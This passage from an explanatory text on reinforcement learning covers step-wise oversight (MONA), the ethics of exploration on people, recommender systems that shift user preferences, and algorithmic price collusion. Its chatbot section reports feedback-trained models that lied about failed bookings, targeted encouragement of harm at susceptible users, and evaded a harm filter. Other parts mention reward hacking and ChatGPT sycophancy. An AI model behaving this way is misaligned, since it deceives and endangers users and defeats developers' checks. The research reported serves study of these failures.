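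If a single step contains a whole project, the agent has room to hack within it, but very small steps may give the overseer too little to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. They also describe a compromise in which the agent optimises over a few steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. Optimising over more steps usually makes the agent more capable but leaves more room for hacking.

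The MONA paper proposed the method for future systems whose strategies people could no longer check. It did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they could do limited harm and developers could usually detect reward hacking and correct the reward.

Such systems would probably need a learned overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried one in a small grid world from the original research. Heath saw no hacking, but the agent had little opportunity to hack because it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. With exact approval and far longer training, the figure was 99.9 per cent.

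### Choosing what to reward

The choice depends on how well the designer can measure the outcome and how well an overseer can judge a step.

| | Overseer judges steps well | Overseer judges steps poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome is easy to check** | Outcome reward, with step scores if success is rare | Outcome reward alone |
| **Outcome is hard to check** | Myopic training with approval | Smaller steps or better checks before training |

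An outcome is easy to check only if the agent can't influence the check. A proof checker meets this condition, and so do thorough tests that somebody else wrote and the agent can't edit. Tests the agent wrote itself don't, and user satisfaction may not, because the agent might raise it by changing the users (see the section on people as part of the environment).

Even a sound check can let bad solutions through. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Designers should therefore read some of the highest-scoring solutions throughout training, because reward hacks will appear there first.

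When success is so rare that the agent learns almost nothing from final outcomes, step scores can help it start learning. The designer should keep checking outcomes on at least some problems and plot them separately from the step scores. If the step scores keep rising while the outcomes get worse, the agent is exploiting the scorer.

If the outcome is hard to check, the designer can test the overseer before relying on it. One way is to mix steps with known faults into a sample of good ones and see how the overseer ranks them. The sample should include steps that are correct but useless, like the ten identical tests, because an overseer that looks only for errors will approve them.

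## Exploring when the actions are tried on people

A chess program can try a poor move against itself without harming anyone, but trying a reply that may not work at the help desk means giving it to a caller. In the earlier example, where a new reply is tested against one that works 60 per cent of the time, a single trial lowers one caller's chance of a fix by 0.1 and raises the expected chance for each later caller by 0.033. With 1,000 callers still to come, the trial adds about 33 fixes on average, all of them for later callers.

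*Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) describes this as typical of exploration, in which the person exploring bears the whole loss and many later users share the gain. Regret is the sum of everybody's losses, so minimising it doesn't determine whether a thousand people each lose a little or the same few people lose every time.

### Consent, unequal burdens and automatic experiments

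In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) judge such systems by three principles from the Belmont Report, which a US commission published in 1979 to guide research on human subjects. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising their risk, and justice means distributing risk fairly. At the help desk, respect for persons would require telling callers that some replies are being tested. Beneficence would rule out any reply that might damage a device, and justice would rule out testing every new reply on the night callers just because they complain less.

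Bird and colleagues argue that autonomous experiments have their own risks and that some common safeguards are hard to apply to them. An ethics committee can review an ordinary experiment because somebody has written down the versions, the share of people who get each one and the end date. A bandit algorithm changes the shares as results arrive and may never stop, so the committee would have to approve a rule for generating experiments without knowing which ones it will generate.

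Many of these systems never go before an ethics committee. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* notes that research institutions must review how scientists obtain consent for experiments on people, while companies that compare two versions of a product need not meet the same standard.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defends some experiments without consent in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015). She argues that testing a change on some people can be more ethical than imposing it on everyone by intuition, and that people wrongly see risk only in the test. If the help desk switched all of its next 10,000 callers to the new reply on a hunch, it would lose 1,000 fixes on average, while a test on 200 callers would lose 20. Her argument is good against untested changes but weaker when the alternative is to keep a reply known to work, and it doesn't explain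 why the desk couldn't tell callers about the test.

Avoiding exploration can also be unfair. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some subgroups may bear more of the burden of exploration, and that giving every patient the treatment that currently looks best may slow learning and be unfair to patients about whom too little is known. If doctors never try a new drug on older patients, those patients avoid the risk, but nobody finds out whether the drug would help them.

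### How one group can make another worse off

Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that having more users, and therefore more data, can harm a minority. In their example, an app gives directions to drivers who have to cross one of two bridges. Of every 10,000 drivers, 9,500 form a majority who can reach only the top bridge. In the minority, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can reach either, so the app's advice matters only to those 25.

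Suppose drivers get to work on time on 60 per cent of trips over the better bridge and 50 per cent over the other. Suppose also that the app uses UCB1, which adds a bonus to each option's success rate, with a larger bonus for options that have had fewer trials. After 10,000 drivers, the top bridge has had about 9,500 trips and gets a bonus of 0.04, while the bottom bridge has had about 500 and gets 0.19. If the top bridge is better, it scores 0.64 and the bottom bridge scores 0.69, so the app sends drivers who have a choice to the worse bridge.

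If the app served only the minority, it would have data from 475 trips over the bottom bridge and at most 25 over the top. The bonus would be 0.16 for the bottom bridge and at least 0.70 for the top, and the app would send the same drivers over the top bridge. Including the majority's data removes the app's reason to explore the top bridge and leaves the bottom one looking uncertain.

| Better bridge | On-time arrivals the 25 lose when the app serves everyone | On-time arrivals they lose when it serves only the minority |
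|---|---|---|
| Top | 2.5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2.5 |

The second row shows that the majority can also help. The same bridge is better for everyone who can reach it, so the harm comes entirely from exploration and not from any difference in what the two groups want.

A better algorithm can't always achieve the smaller loss. Raghavan and colleagues set the gap between the bridges to 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers. With 10,000 drivers the gap is 0.01, but an average over 475 trips has a standard error of about 0.023, so the data can't show which bridge is better. If the two bridges are equally likely to be the better one, the minority's expected regret under any algorithm grows at least in proportion to √T. Yet an optimistic algorithm that happened to serve the right population would have kept that regret below a constant.

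The example proves only that such harm is possible, and the loss is small, at 2.5 late arrivals in 10,000 trips. Raghavan and colleagues also show that the harm nearly vanishes under the greedy algorithm when cases vary enough for it to learn without exploring, but a driver who can reach only one bridge doesn't provide that variety.

### When everybody leaves exploring to others

An app could avoid imposing experiments on people by publishing all its results and letting them choose. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models this with customers who arrive one at a time, see which of two products each earlier customer chose and how it turned out, then pick one and add their own result. If each customer picks the product with the better average, together they carry out the greedy algorithm without anyone having designed it.

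Customers in the model can also be optimistic or pessimistic. Each may use any estimate inside a confidence interval around the average, and a parameter η (eta) sets the interval's width. The chance that nearly everyone ends up with the worse product is at least of the order of e^(−cη), where c is a constant. This chance doesn't shrink as more customers arrive, so the expected loss grows in proportion to their number. However pessimistic the customers are, this failure is about as likely as it is with unbiased customers.

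A few optimists help a great deal. If a share q of the customers always judge a product by the top of its interval, the total loss is at most of the order of

T × e^(−cη) + η/q

If we set the constants to 1 for illustration, the bound for 10,000 customers with η = 9.2 is about 10 when all of them are optimists and 93 when only a tenth are. With η = 3 and a tenth optimistic, the bound is 528. A few very optimistic customers therefore help more than mild optimism does. But they bear the burden of exploring for everybody else, and their reviews may not represent people with other tastes.

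People often make several choices in a row, which gives them a reason to explore for themselves. In Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, each person makes a fixed number of decisions, knows all earlier results and plans those decisions as well as possible. For example, people might try several ways of prompting an AI system and share what worked. Sometimes this is enough for everybody to learn which option is best. If each of two products performs the same way every time, and a person with two tries cares only about the better result, the first person tries both and everybody learns which is better.

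The failure returns when results vary by chance. The 2026 study proves that, with two options and a small cost for each try, expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of people, whether they care about the sum of their results, the best one or the worst one.

The help desk's two replies show why. Suppose each user makes six choices between the known reply, which works 60 per cent of the time, and the new one. The first user has enough choices to make one trial of the new reply worthwhile. If it fails, the new reply's expected success rate drops to 1/3, and it would take three successes in a row to raise it above 0.6. Six choices are too few to make that worth attempting, so nobody tries the new reply again. In 8 per cent of cases, the first trial fails even though the new reply is better, and every later user then gets the worse reply.

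### Persuading people to explore

A planner who sees everyone's results can encourage exploration by controlling what people learn. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) analyses the simplest case. In a small example, the first of two options is worth 1 to everyone with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The second is worth 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. Its average of 0.5 is lower, so the first visitor picks the first option, and the planner sees what it was worth.

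If the planner reveals the result, the next visitor tries the second option only when the first is worthless, which happens 40 per cent of the time. When the first is worth 1, nobody tries the second, even if it is worth 2.

Suppose the planner instead gives only a recommendation. It recommends the second option whenever the first was worthless, and just under two-thirds of the time when the first was worth 1. A visitor who knows this rule and is recommended the second option can work out that the first is now slightly more likely to be worthless than not. Its expected worth is therefore just below 0.5, so the visitor follows the advice. The second option now gets tried almost 80 per cent of the time.

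| What the planner does | Chance that the second visitor tries the second option | Second visitor's expected reward | Each later visitor's expected reward, if the planner then reveals everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the first result | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gives only a recommendation | almost 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With more than two later visitors, the total reward is higher when the planner withholds the result.

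If rewards vary by chance, one trial isn't enough, so Slivkins hides exploration among ordinary advice. With a small probability ε, the planner recommends the option a bandit algorithm selects for testing, and otherwise it recommends the option that looks best. People can't tell which kind of advice they have received. In this example, his general condition, which is conservative, would allow about one exploratory recommendation in thirty. His bound on the planner's regret then includes thirty times the bandit algorithm's regret over those exploratory rounds.

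The planner can be accused of manipulating people, since it sometimes recommends the second option while knowing that the first is worth more on average. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, defend the approach as fair because nobody does worse on average by following the advice than by ignoring it. In the example, the second visitor expects 0.6 with or without the advice, but would expect 0.8 if the planner revealed the result. The defence therefore depends on whether visitors have a right to the planner's information.

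It also depends on visitors understanding the rule. The mathematics assumes that they know how often the planner explores, trust it to keep to that rate and calculate their expected rewards correctly. A visitor who takes "recommended for you" literally has been misled. Slivkins acknowledges that real people may also dislike being singled out for exploration or refuse advice given without evidence.

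Mansour and colleagues suggest medical trials as a better setting, because researchers already withhold interim results to keep doctors and patients from favouring the treatment that has done better so far. Patients who join a trial can agree beforehand to having results withheld. Paying people to explore avoids secrecy, but it may attract mainly poorer patients, and money doesn't fully make up for a bad medical outcome.

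Persuasion can also fail completely. Immorlica and colleagues give an example with two kinds of user and two equally likely states of the world. On average, the familiar option is worth 2.5 to each kind of user and the unfamiliar one is worth 2. In either state, though, one kind would get 4 from the unfamiliar option instead of 3 from the familiar one.

If the planner knows each user's kind, one result from the familiar option reveals the state, and the planner can then recommend the unfamiliar option to the right people. If it doesn't know, results of 2 and 3 are equally likely in both states, so the planner learns nothing from them and no advice can persuade anyone to try the unfamiliar option. In this case, keeping personal details private prevents the planner from learning.

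### Adaptive trials and the dispute over ECMO

In an adaptive clinical trial, researchers change the trial as results arrive, for example by giving more patients the treatment that is doing better. This helps patients in the trial but can make the comparison less precise.

Suppose treatment A works for 70 per cent of patients and B for 50 per cent. With 200 patients split equally, 120 recover on average, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.068. With 160 patients on A and 40 on B, 132 recover on average, but the standard error rises to 0.087. An 80:20 trial would need about 329 patients to match the precision of the equal split. Only 66 patients would then get B instead of 100, but the trial would take longer, and people outside it would wait longer for the answer.

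A design that aims only for precision may give more patients the worse treatment. It uses Neyman allocation, which assigns patients to each treatment in proportion to how much its outcomes vary. Here it would give B, the worse treatment, to 104 of the 200 patients. *Clip-OGD* (2023), which develops an adaptive version of this rule, weighs it against the aim of treating as many people as possible with the better option. It concludes from the Belmont Report that no single allocation plan is most ethical in all circumstances.

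The best-known dispute concerns extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to a newborn's blood outside the body. In 1985 Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported a trial of ECMO on infants whose lungs were failing. They assigned treatments by a "randomised play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing a ball from an urn for each infant. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. Each success adds a ball for the treatment used, and each failure adds one for the alternative.

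The first infant received ECMO and survived, so two of the three balls were then ECMO balls. The second received conventional treatment and died, which brought the ECMO balls to three out of four. The next ten infants all received ECMO and survived. In total, eleven infants survived on ECMO and one died on conventional treatment.

The rule worked as its designers intended, since only one infant received the treatment that seemed worse. But that infant was the only comparison, and one death is very little evidence of how many infants would survive without ECMO.

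A group in Boston reported a second trial in 1989. Doctors assigned infants to the two treatments with equal probability until four had died on one, then gave every later infant the other. In the first phase, six of ten infants survived on conventional treatment and all nine on ECMO. If the treatments had been equally good, all four deaths would have fallen in the conventional group about 5 per cent of the time. In the next phase, 19 of 20 infants survived on ECMO. Critics objected that the doctors had withheld a treatment they had reason to think was better, and that they had sought consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO.

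Doubts remained, and British hospitals ran a larger trial that gave infants an equal chance of either treatment throughout. By the time its organisers stopped it early, 30 of the 93 infants assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. About 24 more infants would have lived if the conventional-care group had died at the same rate as the ECMO group.

Those deaths are a strong reason to have acted on the earlier results, but the British result also showed why people had wanted more evidence. Almost a third of the infants assigned to ECMO died, compared with one of the 40 treated with it in the two American trials. The hospitals and patients differed, but a doctor who relied on the American figures would have expected far more infants to survive.

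### Testing travellers at the Greek border

In summer 2020, Greece had enough COVID-19 tests for only about a sixth of the households arriving each day. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the system that decided whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August until around the end of October. In August and September, Eva processed forms from about 41,830 households a day.

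Every household submitted a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva grouped travellers by country, region, age and sex, and used recent tests to estimate how common infection was in each group. It then gave each group a score that combined this estimate with its uncertainty. The score is related to the Gittins index. Travellers selected for a test isolated for a day or two until the result came back.

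Eva's designers reserved some tests for groups about which they knew little, because infection rates could change quickly. If the rate in one group jumped to 1 per cent, the change would go undetected without tests, but 100 tests a day would find at least one case within three days 95 per cent of the time.

Models that used each country's publicly reported cases, deaths and testing figures were barely better than chance at identifying which countries' travellers had high infection rates.

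Two things made this problem harder than the help desk's. Test results took up to 48 hours, so a standard algorithm might keep sending tests to the same uncertain group while earlier results were pending. Eva therefore updated its uncertainty as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected information had already arrived. Unreliable internet connections at remote ports also meant that Eva had to make all its choices at the start of the day.

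During the peak season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. At the typical infection rate of about 2 in 1,000, the 5,400 tests a day would find 11 cases if assigned at random and 20 if assigned by Eva. Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's public statistics. In October, when fewer travellers arrived and a larger share of them were tested, the ratio to random testing fell to 1.36.

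These comparisons are good evidence that learning from recent tests helps, but they don't isolate the effect of exploration. That would require comparing Eva with a version that always tested the groups with the highest estimated rates.

People kept control of the most consequential decisions. Eva's estimates helped officials decide which countries' travellers had to show a negative test before arriving, a requirement that cut non-essential travel by about 39 per cent. Officials didn't want to commit to a fixed threshold for imposing it. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, explains that the designers chose methods whose reasoning they could show to policymakers, because the system needed the policymakers' trust.

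### Hiring as exploration

Some exploratory actions, such as a job interview, give people an opportunity rather than a burden like a test at the border. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman treat the choice of whom to interview as a contextual bandit. An employer can learn how well applicants do only by interviewing them, so a model trained on past recruits keeps favouring the kinds of applicant the firm already knows.

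Suppose a firm has hired 25 per cent of the 400 people it interviewed with a familiar background, and three of the 16, or 19 per cent, with an unfamiliar one. A model that only exploits ranks applicants with the familiar background higher. If the firm adds two standard errors to each rate, the scores become 29 per cent for the familiar background and 38 per cent for the unfamiliar one, so the firm interviews an applicant with the unfamiliar background.

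Li and her co-authors used records from a large American company to estimate that an algorithm with such a bonus would select applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters chose. It would also more than double the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic, from about 10 per cent. Ordinary supervised models also improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

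The estimates come from past records, which creates the difficulties discussed in the section on testing. Success was also measured by the company's own hiring decisions, so if interviewers were biased, the algorithm would learn to predict their bias. The bonus also disadvantages other applicants, because somebody from the familiar group loses an interview to a person who may turn out to be less suitable. Some researchers define fairness in a way that forbids this, because it requires that a worse candidate never have a higher chance of selection than a better one.

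### Reminders to brush teeth

Anna Trella and colleagues (2025) describe a more tightly controlled experiment in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*. In this trial of 79 people, a system called Oralytics decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send each participant a message encouraging them to brush their teeth. Its algorithm, a contextual bandit related to Thompson sampling, learned from pooled data from all participants.

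The algorithm's reward was brushing quality, measured by an electronic toothbrush, minus a penalty for messages that might lead people to ignore later ones. The penalty built this delayed effect into the immediate reward, so the algorithm did not have to plan 140 decisions ahead.

They also kept the probability of sending a message between 20 and 80 per cent. Each participant could therefore expect at least 28 messages and at least 28 decisions without one, whatever the algorithm had learned. These limits restrict how far the algorithm can personalise the messages, but they let researchers compare outcomes with and without a message in similar situations. People who joined later benefited from earlier participants' data, so the burden of exploration still depended partly on when someone enrolled.

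### Setting limits on exploration

The safest way to limit exploration is to restrict which actions the algorithm can try. An optimistic algorithm will try harmful actions too, so each option needs approval before the experiment begins. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) argues that adaptive experiments need the same protections as ordinary randomised ones, including informed consent and a favourable balance of risk and benefit for every option. This applies even if the algorithm gradually explores less often.

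Minimum and maximum probabilities, such as those in Oralytics, keep the data usable for estimating what an action does. Analysts often weight each result by one divided by the probability of the action. At a probability of 20 per cent the weight is 5, but at 1 per cent it is 100, and a handful of people can then determine the estimate. Like a constant share of random choices, a minimum probability wastes some choices on worse actions. A 20 per cent minimum for reply B would mean 200 fewer fixes for the help desk over 10,000 callers.

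A performance floor limits the total loss. The desk could require that its expected number of fixes always be at least 95 per cent of what the known reply would have achieved. Over 1,000 callers the known reply would fix 600 faults, so the floor is 570. The desk could give the new reply to 50 callers and still meet the floor, even if it never worked. Good results from the new reply would then allow more trials. But a floor on the total does not protect particular groups or people, since all 50 callers could come from the same group. The designer also needs a separate floor for each group and a limit on how often the same person can be chosen for a trial.

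Researchers must set a stopping rule before the results come in. If they check for a difference five times at the usual 5 per cent threshold and stop at the first positive result, they have about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm. To reduce this risk, they can use a stricter threshold at each check. They should also specify in the rule how many people must receive each option before anyone draws a conclusion. The Michigan trial shows that this number is easy to get wrong.

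Consent is harder to obtain when the odds of receiving each treatment keep changing. Participants need to know that chance partly determines what they receive, that earlier results affect the odds, and that they can leave. In the Michigan trial, the probability of receiving ECMO rose from 1/2 for the first infant to 3/4 for the third. When a condition is less urgent, patients who understand such a design have a reason to wait, since those who enrol later are more likely to receive the treatment that has done better so far.

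## Optimising over the long run when people are part of the environment

Limits on exploration protect people from individual harmful actions, but an agent can also affect people by slowly changing what they want. In the daily-prompt example, a longer horizon benefited users because annoyed users left and the app lost future rewards from them. In that model, users could change only by leaving. If people's tastes and habits can change too, those tastes and habits are part of the state, and an agent that looks far enough ahead can raise its return by changing them.

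### When changing people pays

Suppose a video app has two types of user. Broad users like many kinds of video, and a day of videos that suit them earns the app a reward of 1. Hooked users want angry political clips, and a day of those earns 1.3. If the app shows a broad user a day of these clips, it earns only 0.6, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the user becomes hooked and stays that way.

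Serving a broad user's present taste is worth 1/(1 − γ). The value W of showing that user the clips every day satisfies

W = 0.6 + γ × [0.1 × 1.3/(1 − γ) + 0.9 × W]

The first term in the bracket is the chance of producing a hooked user multiplied by the value of that user, and the second term covers users who remain broad.

| Discount factor per day | Serve the present taste | Show the clips |
|---|---|---|
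| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 123.6 |

The clips become the better policy once γ exceeds 0.93, a horizon of about two weeks.

Now suppose the app offers Spanish lessons instead of angry clips. Beginners enjoy lessons less than cartoons, so a day of lessons earns 0.6 instead of 1, but it also has a 10 per cent chance of making them fluent enough to enjoy Spanish films, which earn 1.3 a day from then on. Every number is the same as before, so the agent makes the same choices. Lowering γ to 0.9 stops the app from hooking users on angry clips, but also from teaching them Spanish. The reward doesn't show which change people would welcome.

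A short horizon removes the incentive to change people, but the app may still shift their tastes by accident, like the click-predicting notification system in the section on horizons.

### What recommendation platforms have built

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test of a longer horizon on YouTube. The existing system ranked videos partly by the immediate engagement it expected from each one. The test version replaced that prediction with an estimate of engagement over the following days and kept the same network design and inputs. When a user clicked on a video, the training target was the engagement it produced plus the estimated value of the user's next visit. The system discounted later visits according to how much time had passed, because one user may return in an hour and another in a week.

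The test ran for three weeks on a small share of users. These users spent more engaged time per session than users who got the short-term ranking, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. The published results don't show whether the users were more satisfied or whether their tastes changed.

A simulation in the same paper suggests that optimising over a longer horizon can serve people better. The method from the live test raised the average quality score of the chosen items to −0.42, compared with −0.51 for short-term ranking and −0.60 for random choice, and it also raised engagement. But whether higher quality increases engagement in a simulation depends on how the designers model users.

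A second YouTube system used a policy-gradient method to pick candidates from millions of videos. It credited each recommendation with what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours. Adding data from users who received partly random recommendations raised viewing time by 0.07 per cent. A later change, which accounted for users seeing many recommendations at once, raised it by 0.85 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved version became the control for the next test, so these effects can't be added. The tests also compared versions of the same learning system, so they don't show how much better it was than a short-sighted one.

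More recent reports describe platforms extending their horizons in stages. *RecoMind* (2025) describes replacing a supervised system with reinforcement learning as costly and risky. It builds on the existing system instead and optimises satisfaction within a single session, which it presents as a step towards longer horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also works with whole sessions, and its agent learns only from sessions recorded under an earlier policy.

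*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify optimises for listening over months, on the hypothesis that good recommendations help people form lasting habits with particular items. One model predicts whether a user will try an item, and another predicts how strong the resulting habit will be. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of trying a podcast, and a first listen leads to 20 more on average. A hit song has a 30 per cent chance, but a first listen leads to only two more. The expected number of later listens is 2 for the podcast and 0.6 for the song, so a system that optimises for long-term listening recommends the podcast.

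A listener may be glad to have such a habit, as with the Spanish lessons, or may regret it, and measures of use don't distinguish the two. *xMTF* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system on a video platform and evaluates it by daily watch time, which it treats as a measure of users' overall satisfaction. By that measure, our hooked users would count as the most satisfied, even if they regretted the habit.

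### Simulated users whose tastes can shift

No platform in these reports measured how its recommender changed what people wanted. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this in a simulation, where they could observe users' preferences directly.

They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle. Engagement was highest when the item's direction matched the user's preference. Users started with preferences around 130° and tended to move towards preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could earn more reward by moving them there.

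The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement. They gave each item that users chose three scores, based on the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed from random recommendations. They then trained two more recommenders on the sum of the three scores, which penalises shifts away from the last two sets of preferences.

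| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users into one region of the circle. The items the users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original standards. The short-term recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far.

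With the penalty, the long-term recommender had the best total of the four. Its engagement was about 30 per cent lower than without the penalty, but it planned ahead to avoid preference shifts that the short-term recommender could only react to. Including preference change in the objective therefore made the long horizon helpful instead of harmful.

A real platform can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from recorded choices. A penalised recommender trained on this model achieved a true total of 15.5, close to the 16.1 achieved by one trained on the simulated users. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one's total, predicting 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4.

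These results show that the incentive can arise, but not how often it does. The researchers deliberately chose a set-up in which a long-term recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they say real people's preferences probably change in more complex ways. On a real platform, the effect of one recommendation may also be too small for the agent to learn (see the section on horizons). Another drawback of comparing people with their former selves is that it would penalise Spanish lessons as well as angry clips. Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender shouldn't try to keep people's tastes fixed.

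### Chatbots trained to earn a thumbs-up

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a list of videos, because it can argue, reassure and lie. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely.

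In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

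Real people differ in how they respond to bad advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and earlier behaviour. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why 2 per cent is enough. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve of good advice 80 per cent of the time and harmful advice 10 per cent of the time. The other two approve of good advice 30 per cent of the time and harmful advice 90 per cent.

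| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful advice only for the susceptible two | 80.2% |

The targeted policy gets the most reward, so training favours it if the model can tell the users apart. The developer sees approval rise by 1.2 percentage points, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the filter caught the lies, and the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

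All of this happened in conversations of only one or two turns, so it did not require a long horizon. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm, though training was also unstable. People often rate a reply before they discover its consequences, and that was enough to reward deception, so shortening the horizon would not have prevented it.

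The users were language models instructed to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small minority of users to reward it. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which real evaluators became more likely to accept wrong answers after a model had trained on human feedback. That study supports the general mechanism, but in a setting with much less at stake.

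In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one likely cause. The episode shows that ratings from real users can push a model towards flattery, but it isn't evidence that the model targeted vulnerable people.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

When several agents learn in the same market, each is part of the others' environment, and a seller's price today can affect its rival's price tomorrow. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two sellers that set prices by Q-learning. Each seller observed both sellers' previous prices and chose its next price from 15 options. The sellers could not communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit.

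Each seller has a unit cost of 1. If both consider only the current round, they settle on a price of about 1.47, where neither would earn more if only it changed its price. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. We can calculate the profits from the researchers' demand formula.

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
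| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

If both prices are high, A can gain 0.07 by undercutting B for one round. But if B responds by charging 1.47 in the next round and A does the same, A loses 0.12 compared with keeping the high price. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.95, that round of retaliation makes undercutting a mistake. With γ = 0, the retaliation has no effect on A's objective, so A undercuts.

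The two simulated sellers earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. With four sellers, the figure was still 56 per cent. When the researchers forced one of the two sellers to cut its price for a round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. With γ = 0.35, where even permanent retaliation wouldn't deter undercutting, the two sellers earned only 16 per cent of the extra profit, and much of that could come from rounding to the available prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to collude by rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

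In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers and found similarly high prices and the same response to a forced cut. But in 960 of the pairs, a forced price increase also made the rival cut its price. About nine in ten pairs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a cut therefore doesn't show that the rival was punishing it.

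They then froze one seller's policy and calculated the best possible response to it. Undercutting for a single round usually lost money, as in the original study, but the best response raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. On this account, prices stay high because the sellers stop experimenting before they find a more profitable response. Calvano and colleagues had found much smaller losses from imperfect play, and about half of the pairs in their main example were in equilibrium. The two studies trained their sellers under somewhat different rules. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated their checks under the original rules, but with only five pairs.

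Customers pay more whatever the explanation, but the explanation matters for regulators. If high prices depend on habits that two sellers developed together, separating them should help. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped sellers from learning and paired them with sellers they had not trained with, the price increase above the competitive level shrank by 80 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar drop in profits, but their sellers could continue learning, and profits recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, so separation might help only for a while.

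### Evidence from real markets

The simulated sellers typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at one price change every five minutes and 97 years at one an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) objects that this is too slow and turns to a faster learning method that uses neural networks. Companies can also train their software in simulators first, although the drop in profits with new partners suggests that this gives them only a head start.

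Field evidence shows that pricing software can raise prices, but not that the software learned to collude. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market of two adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. We would expect this pattern if the programs were responding to each other. The review also cites signs of tacit collusion among repricing programs on Amazon. However, researchers usually can't see the code, and simple rules such as "match the rival's price" can also keep prices high without learning.

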